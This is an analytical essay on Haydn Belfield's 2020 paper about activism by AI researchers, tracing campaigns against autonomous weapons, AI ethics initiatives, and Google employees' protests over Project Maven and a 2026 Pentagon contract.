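# Haydn Belfield's 2020 assessment of activism by AI researchers

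## What the paper asked and how it judged success

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) is a six-page conference paper about the political campaigns that artificial intelligence researchers and technology workers ran between 2013 and 2019. Belfield was then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a University of Cambridge institute that studies threats to humanity's survival. The paper appeared at the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which two professional bodies for computer scientists jointly held in New York on 7 and 8 February 2020.

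By 2020, AI researchers had signed mass letters against autonomous weapons and founded institutes for AI ethics and safety, and thousands of Google employees had protested against a Pentagon contract that the company then chose not to renew. Journalists had covered this activism at length, but scholars had not. Belfield asked what explained it and what its prospects were. The paper's epigraph is a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because they are in short supply. Half of Belfield's explanation builds on this point.

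### What counts as activism

Belfield uses "activism" for almost any social or political campaigning, organising or advocacy. This includes strikes and boycotts, as well as private talks with officials, evidence to government inquiries, the drafting of standards and the founding of new organisations or research fields. He defines the "AI community" just as broadly, as anyone who would describe themselves as working on AI, plus those who analyse its effects or campaign about them. It includes researchers, engineers, academics, graduate students, campaigners, non-profit staff and some technology workers more generally. He concentrates on people in corporate and academic laboratories in the United States and Europe.

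Belfield applies his terms broadly in a few of his examples. He lists the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, among the groups that the community established, and a footnote explains that members of the AI community had proposed it and argued for it. He also lists OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and had become a company by the time he wrote. He includes the Google walkout of November 2018, a one-day strike over sexual harassment and misconduct, although the grievance had no particular connection with AI and presumably most of the 20,000 participants did not work on it.

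This breadth affects what counts as a success. If founding an organisation is a form of activism, the new organisation is both the campaign and its result, so the campaigners can hardly fail. Belfield doesn't examine whether most of the groups on his list went on to change anyone's conduct. OpenAI is also an awkward entry because a laboratory founded by researchers is an employer, and its own staff may one day have to confront its managers.

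### Two theories and an appendix

The cases fall into three groups: lethal autonomous weapons (weapons that can select and kill targets by themselves), ethics and safety, and organising by employees. Belfield analyses them all using two bodies of theory, one about experts who advise governments and one about workers who bargain with employers.

The first rests on the idea of an epistemic community, which Belfield takes from the political scientist Peter Haas. This is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field who share beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. Officials facing a technical problem they do not understand turn to these experts to explain it, and may also adopt some of their aims. Belfield's historical example is the circle of nuclear scientists and strategists who helped shape the Anti-Ballistic Missile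 Treaty of 1972.

The theory of workers' influence starts from the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice. Someone who dislikes what an organisation is doing can leave (exit), as when an engineer resigns over a military project, or try to change it from inside (voice), as when an engineer signs a letter to the chief executive. The labour economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff applied the idea to trade unions, which they argued give workers a collective voice as well as higher wages. Belfield extends it to demands about a firm's public conduct, and points to the employee groups that pressed American companies to take a stand on gay and transgender rights.

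Whether anyone listens to AI researchers depends on their bargaining power, which is their ability to harm the other side if the two fail to agree, and to avoid or withstand harm themselves. Suppose a machine-learning specialist can find an equally good job within weeks, while her employer would need most of a year to replace her. She risks little by refusing a project, while her employer could lose a great deal, so her threat to leave gives her objections weight.

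Belfield borrows two lists of five conditions that favour success, one from each literature. The political scientist Mai'a Cross wrote the list on expert communities, and Kenneth Dau-Schmidt and Benjamin Ellis wrote the one on unions and employers. Belfield asks whether each condition held for the AI community in 2020 and whether it would continue to hold.

| Condition for success | Belfield's reading in 2020 | What he expected |
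|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | | |
| The issue is uncertain and prominent | Favourable | Still complex and prominent, though the sense of crisis may fade |
| Access to decision-makers | Favourable, in companies and governments | Continued access |
| Respected data, technical subject matter, aims that fit existing institutions | Favourable, for example data on biased or mistaken systems | Better data, except on the human toll of autonomous weapons not yet in use |
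| Influence at an early or technocratic stage | Favourable | Harder, as the terms of debate settle and politics intrudes |
| Credibility, and more cohesion than rivals | Fairly favourable | Credibility steady, cohesion unclear |
| **Workers** | | |
| Nature of the product | Favourable: services need constant upkeep, and consumer firms fear bad publicity | Little change |
| Structure of bargaining | Unfavourable: few unions, many non-disclosure agreements | Little change without new laws |
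| Technology of production | Favourable: skilled staff are hard to replace | Weaker if work shifts from research to routine implementation |
| General economic conditions | Favourable: demand for talent exceeds supply | Unclear |
| Commitment to collective action | Fairly favourable | Unclear |

In an appendix, Belfield adds a third theory, from the political scientist George Tsebelis. A veto player is a person or group that must agree before the status quo can change. Change is harder when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when each is more united internally. Belfield applies this to American military AI. Few leading laboratories were then developing autonomous weapons for the US government, and both the government and some company managers wanted closer collaboration. He writes that they seem to have thought they were the only two players until the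 employees turned out to be a third. But Tsebelis developed the idea for parliaments, presidents and parties, whose consent a constitution or coalition requires. Engineers' consent is necessary only if the work cannot go ahead without them, so their veto is bargaining power again and lasts only as long as they are hard to replace.

### The verdict

Belfield concluded that success so far had "hinged on" a coherent shared culture and the bargaining power that came from high demand for scarce talent. He thought the window for influence might be shrinking but was unlikely to close. He left open whether the successes would continue, since he could not say if AI specialists would stay scarce or if a much larger community would stay united.

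Belfield never states a test for success, but he seems to apply a fairly lenient one, in which getting an issue taken seriously is enough. He concedes that the community had neither secured an international ban on autonomous weapons nor stopped military research. He still counts the campaign as a success because it had put the weapons on the diplomatic agenda and strained relations between the Pentagon and technology firms, especially Google. That standard is defensible for a young campaign, and he adds that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had looked similar at the same stage. But agenda-setting is a long way from changing what armies buy, and his conclusion uses "clear successes" to describe both agenda-setting and a company's decision to drop a contract.

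### How much the cases can prove

Belfield calls his cases "broadly illustrative", and most of them went well for the activists, which makes it hard to learn why they succeeded. If every successful campaign had a united workforce, unity may have been the cause, but perhaps the failed campaigns had united workforces too, and one would have to look at them to find out. Belfield had some material for this comparison. In June 2018 employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce published letters against their companies' work with US immigration and border agencies, and he reports that these efforts were not so clearly successful. These firms also competed for scarce technical talent, and their staff used the same tactic in the same year as Google's staff. He mentions the letters in a short paragraph but doesn't examine why the results differed.

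Belfield judges nine of the ten conditions on his checklist favourable and one unfavourable, but he does not weight them. A reader therefore cannot tell which conditions contributed to the campaigns' success, or how many could have been unfavourable before the campaigns failed. Cohesion is especially hard to assess, because part of the evidence for it is that people campaigned together, which is also what it is supposed to explain. He does offer some independent signs of a common culture, such as shared conferences and a habit of publishing research free of charge.

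Belfield also does not estimate what would have happened without the activism. The effect of a protest is the probability of the outcome given the protest, minus its probability had nobody protested. Protests against other technologies suggest how to approach this estimate. Two well-known plans for outdoor experiments in solar geoengineering, which means reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, both collapsed amid public opposition. Harvard researchers shelved a balloon test in Sweden in 2021, within weeks of a critical letter from the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups, so the letter very probably mattered. A British team called off a similar test in 2012, but some of the engineers had applied for a patent on related equipment, and the lead scientist gave that conflict of interest as the reason. The protesters deserve much less credit in the British case, a difference that would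 be lost by simply counting cancelled experiments. Belfield does not investigate causes in this way for Google or anyone else.

In his acknowledgements, Belfield thanks activists and diplomats for speaking to him anonymously, but he doesn't say how many he interviewed, what he asked, or which claims rest on their answers. One likely candidate is his statement that AI researchers correctly anticipated the positions of national delegations in the weapons talks, for which he cites no source. It was reasonable to promise diplomats anonymity, but he could still have marked the claims that came from interviews.

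Belfield says that the case section exists to motivate the theoretical discussion, and he refers readers who want a fuller record to the annual reviews of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI. He also calls for much of the missing work, including figures on talent supply and demand, research into what holds the community together, and studies of other regions, industries and theories. This is a fair answer to most of the complaints above, given that the paper is six pages long and scholars had barely touched the subject. It does not fully justify the causal claim in the abstract about what success "hinged on", which is stated without these qualifications.

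A later study, *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* by Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), selected its cases more systematically. They searched a public database of AI incidents, two earlier academic collections and press reports. They found 87 candidate disputes and kept 43 in which identifiable people made concrete demands of identifiable institutions. They included failures, and three researchers checked the coding. They found that success was often partial or reversible. Visible, well-organised coalitions still lost when their demands conflicted with an institution's core interests and the harm they warned of had not yet happened.

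One pair of cases that Pi and colleagues compare bears directly on Belfield's explanation. Google withdrew from Project Maven, the Pentagon contract of 2018, after employees opposed it. It did not withdraw from Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, when employees later opposed that, and Pi and colleagues point out that the Nimbus contract barred Google from withdrawing its services. The employer was the same and the workforce broadly similar, so a shared culture and scarce talent probably don't fully explain the outcomes, and what the company would lose by giving in matters too. The comparison is only suggestive, since the labour market and the mood inside Google may have changed between the two disputes. Like Belfield, Pi and colleagues also credit the employees' protest with halting Maven, without estimating what Google would have done without it.

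### The author's position and the paper's reception

Belfield belongs, by his own definition, to the community whose achievements he assessed. He discloses in a footnote that he was an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute on his list of new organisations. His University of Oxford profile page, *Haydn Belfield*, lists him as a doctoral candidate in international relations who worked in research and project management at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk from January 2017. Before that, he worked for a Labour member of the UK Parliament and for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving. These ties don't discredit the paper, and his contacts probably got him the interviews, but they do mean that someone sympathetic to the community decided what counted as a success.

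Later writers have used the paper mainly as a source of facts and vocabulary. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) repeats its two explanations, culture and scarce talent, and adopts its focus on researchers and engineers in corporate and academic laboratories. She builds on it to argue that these workers are political actors, but notes that their resistance seems to have lessened in recent years. In *What Makes Employees Become Activists*, a book chapter on employee activism in AI, Jin and You cite Belfield for the view that employees are more integral to the AI community than business owners are, though he made the narrower claim that almost all members of the community are employees. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Belfield co-wrote, also cites the paper.

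In a later paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), written at the Leverhulme Centre, Belfield proposes that governments control access to advanced chips and make compliance with safety rules the condition for buying them. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit whose open letters feature prominently in the 2020 paper, funded the research. As in the 2020 paper, the argument depends on a scarce input that AI companies need, but the input is now hardware, which governments can withhold.

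## Researchers' campaigns on autonomous weapons and on AI ethics and safety

A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in early 2013 to press for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Late that year, the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, agreed to start discussing these weapons. Belfield writes that AI researchers played key roles throughout. They helped persuade arms-control groups to adopt the issue, helped start the UN talks, and stayed involved in them.

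Good evidence supports the claim that campaigners put autonomous weapons on the diplomatic agenda. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, report that governments almost unanimously credit the campaign with this. The campaign here means the whole coalition, however, so AI researchers' share of the credit is less certain.

### Letters and a boycott

The campaigners' key tactic was the mass open letter, though they also lobbied diplomats in person and in 2017 released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made to spread online. Signatories of the first letter, in July 2015, warned of a "military AI arms race". Sauer (2016) reports in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by October 2016, and Belfield puts the total at 4,500 by the time of his paper. Another letter followed in 2017, when the CCW states replaced their informal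 meetings of experts with a Group of Governmental Experts, which has run the talks since.

In April 2018, fifty researchers pledged to end all collaboration with every part of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). A research centre there was working with Hanwha Systems, a leading South Korean arms company, and the researchers feared that the centre would develop autonomous weapons. The boycott put more at stake for them than signing a letter, which carries little risk. Belfield writes that KAIST "soon clarified" that it would not work on such weapons, but gives no dates.

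The KAIST boycott is probably the clearest success in the weapons case, but it was also an easy one. The signatories could withhold collaboration, which a research university needs, and KAIST could meet their single demand with a public statement. If KAIST had never intended to build autonomous weapons, the boycott produced a useful promise but changed no plans. Belfield does not say whether the work with Hanwha continued. Researchers have no comparable leverage over a foreign ministry, so the episode is weak evidence about the prospects for a treaty.

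### Four conditions for expert influence

Belfield explains the experts' early progress using Mai'a Cross's list of conditions for expert influence, four of which concern the issue and its politics rather than the experts' own cohesion. According to Cross, experts have more influence when an issue is both uncertain and salient, because officials seek help with problems they consider important but don't yet understand. Belfield thought the sense of crisis about AI might fade, but it has not faded over autonomous weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, and Pope Leo XIV has urged quick action, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

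Experts also need access to decision-makers and a sense of what the other actors want. Belfield was more confident that AI researchers would keep their access than that they would continue to anticipate what other actors would do. Access is a fairly weak advantage, since a minister can listen to an expert and still side with the defence ministry.

Cross's next condition is "policy field coherence", which covers respected data, technical subject matter and compatible aims. Data on biased systems counted in AI researchers' favour. Aradau and Bunz, in *Dismantling the apparatus of domination*, describe a good example that is hard to dispute and points directly to a remedy. The activist Joy Buolamwini found that about 70% of the faces in a standard dataset for testing facial recognition were male and 80% were white. The dataset now carries a warning that it is not representative.

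Autonomous weapons had no comparable record of victims because no army had used them, and Belfield warned that this gap might continue to limit the case for a ban. He was right. Before the November 2026 talks, the US government argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Casualty figures from recent wars do not refute this argument. The UN attributes 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), but people still control those drones remotely. ABC News reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, though not on a wide scale.

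Campaigners won a ban without casualty data in 1995, when the CCW states prohibited blinding laser weapons before armies had fielded them. Rosert and Sauer explain that people could easily imagine being blinded, and that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gave governments expert advice on the injuries. The great powers were also less hostile to a ban. The United States and the Soviet Union had renounced the use of such lasers against each other in 1989, whereas the United States and Russia now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons.

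The remaining condition is timing, since experts have more influence early, before positions harden, or while officials still treat an issue as technical. Belfield credited the activism of 2015 with shaping the terms in which governments later wrote their AI principles and strategies. He expected later influence to be harder, although new capabilities, such as language models, would keep creating new problems. The weapons talks have since gone the way he feared, and the governments that now oppose a treaty have formed their own views of what they would lose under one.

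### The comparison with landmines and cluster munitions

Belfield gave no dates for his comparison with the landmine and cluster-munition campaigns, and the dates do not favour it.

| Campaign | Launch | Inconclusive CCW review conferences | Treaty | Time from launch to treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | 1992 | 1996 | 1997 | About 5 years |
| Cluster munitions | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | About 5 years |
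| Autonomous weapons | 2013 | 2016, 2021, 2026 | None | More than 13 years so far |

When Belfield presented his paper, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was almost seven years old. Both earlier campaigns had won their treaties by that age. He may have meant a stage in the diplomacy rather than a number of years, and the CCW had held an inconclusive review conference on autonomous weapons in 2016, as it had on the other two weapons. But supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons kept pursuing it through the CCW, whereas supporters of the earlier bans had left that forum soon after the conference failed.

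Belfield's description of the CCW obscures this difference. He calls it the forum for negotiations over banning cluster munitions, landmines and blinding lasers. States did discuss all three there, but Rosert and Sauer point out that the laser protocol is the only weapons ban negotiated within the CCW. When its members failed to agree on landmines and cluster munitions, governments that supported bans set up separate conferences, where a two-thirds majority could adopt a text if consensus failed.

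The CCW has no such fallback, so a single state can stop a new protocol. Each of the convention's 128 member states is exactly what George Tsebelis meant by a veto player, a term Belfield stretched to cover American engineers. The United States and Russia never joined the landmine or cluster-munition treaties, but they could not prevent other countries from concluding them. Their opposition matters much more when the talks are held in the CCW.

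In *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*, written for World Politics Review after the 2021 conference, the political scientist Charli Carpenter considered why campaigners had stayed with the CCW. She argued that they use its meetings to recruit friendly governments, and that the pandemic had disrupted this work. She also called the harm from autonomous weapons "more speculative" and said activists disagreed about what exactly was wrong with them. Above all, no government had offered to host and pay for separate negotiations, as Canada had for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. Carpenter thought one soon would, and felt certain that the next treaty talks would not be in Geneva, but the talks were still there in November 2026.

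It is not obvious that campaigners should leave. Carpenter believes that the earlier treaties changed the behaviour even of countries that never signed, by making the weapons disreputable. 日本時事新聞 sets out the opposing worry from Japan's point of view, that a treaty binds only the countries that join it, so Japan would accept limits while Russia, China and North Korea might not. Rosert and Sauer preferred to stay and challenge the consensus rule by lobbying for majority votes. They also advised campaigners to demand a positive duty of human control over weapons instead of a ban, and to base the case on human dignity. The usual argument is that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. That argument had worked against landmines, but Rosert and Sauer thought it less clear that autonomous weapons would break the rule requiring that distinction.

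### The review conference of November 2026

The United States and Russia were raising objections well before the conference opened. On 4 September 2026, as the expert group finished its preparatory work, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that these objections already put an agreement in doubt. In late October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which decides by majority, voted on a resolution urging CCW members to move to negotiations. According to 日本時事新聞, 163 states voted in favour, nine abstained, including China, and five voted against: the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus.

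The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a binding protocol and have a draft ready in 2027. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The ICRC and Guterres also wanted binding rules. The United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding document, which it said governments could apply at once and revise as technology changed.

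Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day, kept out observers including the European Union, and refused formal negotiations all week. Other countries resisted binding rules more quietly. Two EU diplomats cited in Stanciuc (2026), *UN talks fail to agree rules for ‘killer robots’*, named the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument" that need not be a protocol.

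Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut back on the last night. He writes for an advocacy group that favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told one another, but his account is consistent with the final wording. At about two in the morning, the draft called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. An hour later the negotiators announced a deal.

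The expert group's new mandate is to write an instrument setting out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put those laws into practice. 日本時事新聞 notes that this goes further than the previous mandate, which covered only the "elements" of an instrument. The group will meet for ten days a year, and its report, due in 2028, is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. Because the group must work by consensus, any member can still block a binding text in 2028.

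The conference endorsed the elements that the expert group had agreed in September. Under these, states should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area of operation, and be able to switch them off where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust a machine too readily. AI researchers have studied both problems for years, so their work may well have had some influence, though this would be hard to prove. The ICRC complained that the group had mostly restated general principles and had not agreed on any prohibition. Max Tegmark, a machine-learning researcher and founder of the Future of Life Institute, told reporters that states had decided it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

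Autonomous weapons are still on the diplomatic agenda, an achievement Belfield described in 2020, and most governments now favour moving to negotiations. Neither development has produced a binding rule, and further persuasion by experts is unlikely to remove the obstacle.

### Safety letters, principles and new institutes

Activism on ethics and safety began with friendlier audiences. A January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico led to an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI. More than 8,000 people signed the letter, which came with a research agenda. A 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, produced the Asilomar AI Principles, which several thousand researchers endorsed. Belfield notes that more than a dozen other sets of principles followed, but he does not show that Asilomar caused them. A company can also publish principles without changing its products.

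The European Commission's expert group on AI is a better case, because it led to something enforceable. Its 52 members came from universities, industry and civil society, and in 2019 they published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Belfield reported strong indications from Margrethe Vestager, an EU commissioner, that future regulation would build on the group's work. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, did build on it. Its preamble cites the group's guidelines and lists their seven principles, and the Act makes some of them, such as human oversight, legal duties for high-risk systems. The Commission had appointed the group and clearly wanted to regulate, so the experts probably affected the content of the law more than its existence. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, which leaves autonomous weapons to the stalled talks in Geneva.

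The organisations on Belfield's list have fared differently. In 2024 the UK government renamed its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping "ethics" from its name. OpenAI became one of the leading developers of AI, and may have sped up the advances that worried many signatories of the 2015 letter. Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League has continued to expose biased systems. Aradau and Bunz value such groups as a counterweight to companies, but observe that the groups depend on universities, donors and research funders. They also describe a dilemma in the work, because a facial-recognition system that identifies black faces more accurately may also be a better tool for watching black people.

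The value of founding an organisation therefore depends on what the organisation goes on to do. Belfield later defended the activists' broader record in an online discussion about what the effective altruism movement had achieved against catastrophic risks. Citing his own paper, he argued that the field of AI ethics and safety would have been much smaller and less influential without their activism. The paper itself makes no such claim about what would otherwise have happened. The claim is plausible for the years around 2015, when few researchers worked on safety and a few conferences and grants could redirect careers, but it is weaker for the 2020s, when chatbots reached the public and would surely have drawn researchers and governments to the subject anyway. The activists may mainly have given the field a head start. Another participant in the discussion conceded that the benefits of building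 a field are hard to see, and that the movement could not point to an important treaty.

### Where researchers draw the line

Aradau and Bunz object to the way researchers' letters divide AI into good and destructive kinds. They cite a November 2021 letter in which more than 140 AI researchers asked the German government to oppose autonomous weapons. The signatories compared themselves to chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons. The 2015 letter made the same comparison, so the criticism applies to it too. Aradau and Bunz argue that such distinctions are "difficult to maintain" because civilian science and military work have long overlapped. Police use image recognition to find faces in a crowd, and weapons use it to find targets in drone footage. Aradau and Bunz add that a focus on frightening future weapons draws attention away from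 present harms, including biased systems and low pay for the workers who label training data.

This is not a very strong argument against a treaty, because a treaty can regulate a use without settling whether the underlying technology is good. The ban on blinding lasers did not require anyone to classify lasers as good or bad, and armies still use them to measure distances and guide munitions. The criticism has more force against the researchers themselves, since someone can refuse in good conscience to build autonomous weapons while writing image-recognition software that an army adapts for targeting. A campaign that objects only to weapons that choose their own targets also does not cover remotely piloted drones, which have killed civilians in Sudan. Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage, fell in this disputed area because it could help people decide whom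 to strike but was not an autonomous weapon.

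## Google employees, Project Maven and the 2026 Pentagon contract

In March 2018, the technology news site Gizmodo revealed Google's work on Project Maven. In April, employees published an open letter against the work. Belfield counts 3,000 signatures. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* gives a later total of about 4,000 and adds that at least 12 employees resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published its AI Principles, which ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and for surveillance that violates international norms.

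Google's concessions were limited. It let the Maven contract run until March 2019, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said when he published the principles that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In October 2018 Google withdrew its bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. Because the second reason was unrelated to the protest, the withdrawal is weaker evidence of employees' influence than the Maven decision.

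The Next Web reports that Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military and intelligence clients, took over Maven, and that the Pentagon has since made it a core military system with funding for several years. The letter largely achieved its demands that Google leave Maven and promise never to build warfare technology, but it probably did not reduce the number of AI-assisted strikes.

### Dragonfly, the walkout and the immigration letters

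In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was secretly developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Employees wrote another open letter. In an email that Belfield quotes, two of them complained that organising against one dubious project after another was "ethics whack-a-mole" and could not be the only safeguard. Belfield doesn't say what became of Dragonfly. A Google executive told a US Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had ended it, but members of Congress had also criticised the project, so the employees deserve only part of the credit.

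The walkout of November 2018 had a more conventional aim. Belfield credits it with helping to end "forced arbitration" for Google's full-time workers, whose contracts had required them to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The contractors who also walked out did not get the same concession.

Belfield suggests that the Trump administration's separation of migrant families prompted the less successful letters at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce. The letters may have achieved less because Microsoft and Amazon already had large government cloud businesses, which a concession would have put at risk, while Google had little military business to lose in 2018.

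Google's own staff later had no more success on immigration. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes raising the issue in January 2026, when he was a research scientist there, after federal officers had killed at least two people. Google had already ignored a large petition against its cloud contracts with the Department of Homeland Security. Turner emailed Pichai and the heads of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, but none of them replied.

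### What Google sells and how it bargains

Belfield takes five sources of bargaining power from Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, two of which concern a firm's products and the structure of its bargaining with staff. A carmaker can sell cars from stock during a strike, but a search engine or cloud service needs constant maintenance, so its owner suffers sooner if staff stop work. Belfield argues that Google is also more exposed to public opinion than Palantir, because Google depends on millions of users, while Palantir relies on a few large clients who are unlikely to leave over a protest.

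OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports the point about publicity. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that customers boycotted ChatGPT after OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Google's contract, which legal experts considered more permissive, attracted less attention, and a consumer business is vulnerable only if consumers notice. The comparison with Palantir also suggests that the companies most sensitive to protest may leave military work to the least sensitive, which is awkward for activists.

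Belfield thought bargaining favoured employers because unions were weak and non-disclosure agreements could keep staff quiet even after they left. Google DeepMind's contracts in Britain also had a clause that barred staff for life from criticising the company. After two researchers resigned over military work in October 2026, colleagues checked their own contracts and began to protest, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). One employee thought the clause mattered even if lawyers doubted that Google could enforce it, because its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, takes the remark from the Washington Post.

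Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Google dropped the restriction for new hires, and that an executive told UK staff the company would not enforce it against people who criticised Google after leaving. Existing contracts still contain the clause, so former employees have to rely on the executive's word. The concession is still useful, and Google gave up little by making it, since suing a former researcher for criticising weapons contracts would have brought far more publicity than the criticism.

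### Google's return to military work

Google rebuilt its military business in stages. In December 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle each won a share of the $9 billion cloud programme that replaced JEDI. In February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, whose remark about researchers' power opens Belfield's paper, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. By March 2026 the Pentagon was offering AI agents built on Google's Gemini model to its three million staff for unclassified work, such as summarising meetings and drafting budgets.

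Google then negotiated over classified work. On 27 April 2026 more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse it entirely, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reports that roughly two-fifths of the signatories worked at DeepMind and another two-fifths in the cloud division. Their main argument was that classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so Google could not see what the military did with its models or enforce any limits it had negotiated.

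Within about a day, news broke that Google had signed a contract letting the Pentagon use the company's AI for "any lawful government purpose". According to press reports quoted by Turner, the parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. The reports say Google must also help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Experts told Nolan that the wording on surveillance and weapons imposes no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Google had apparently wanted stronger limits, since the letter's organisers told AFP that it had proposed terms that would prevent both uses.

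Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. It never announced the contract internally, and one DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues had not heard of it. About 1,000 people had signed the letter by then.

Some employees left. Stenlund (2026), in *Google-chef lämnar i protest*, reports that René Mayrhofer, who had a leading role in Android security at Google, resigned in June with a message saying he hoped the leadership would rediscover its moral compass. Turner published his account of leaving in July. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who worked on making electricity grids more efficient, stopped work the day after the contract became public, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she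 also objected to Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. Before leaving, she tried to persuade colleagues. According to Breese, a senior manager refused to let her raise Nimbus at a team meeting, and posts in which she shared articles containing the word "genocide" disappeared from internal channels.

### The case for working with the military

Hassabis defended the change of policy by saying that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. He argued that Google should work with governments where the benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm. The Pentagon argued that commercial companies should not dictate how the military uses their products during a war or while preparing for one. This argument has considerable merit, because voters can remove a government but not a company's engineers, and an army cannot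 easily depend on software whose supplier may object halfway through an operation. The Pentagon's own policy also requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

Much military work is also hard to object to. Software that intercepts incoming missiles or plans the delivery of supplies may save lives, and refusing all classified work would exclude it. Turner accepted this, and wrote a 25-page proposal that would have allowed defences against incoming munitions, logistics and most intelligence analysis. It would also have required human control over each use of force and forbidden the profiling of people not already under investigation. Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received their assessment.

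These arguments support working with the military better than they support the contract Google signed. "Lawful" is a weak limit on surveillance, because US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, as legal experts told Nolan. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own policy on human judgment. Turner reasonably objects that, unlike the 2018 principles, a promise to weigh benefits against harms does not rule out anything in advance. Google also can hardly weigh the harms of uses it cannot see.

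Defenders of military contracts often add that another supplier will do the work if Google refuses. Palantir's takeover of Maven supports this, but it also weakens the claim that a refusal endangers the country, because the Pentagon still got its software.

### Why the second protest failed

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 | More than 600, later about 1,000 |
| Known resignations | At least 12 | At least 4 |
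| Business at stake | A contract worth a few million dollars | Access to a far larger military market |
| Other companies | Few leading laboratories worked on weapons | OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms |
| Penalty for refusing | None known | The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, which refused |

The share of employees who signed fell more steeply than the number of signatures, from nearly 5% to about 0.5%, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, grew from about 85,000 employees in spring 2018 to about 190,000 at the end of 2025. But senior employees did sign the later letter, and Google's silence about the negotiations probably kept the total down.

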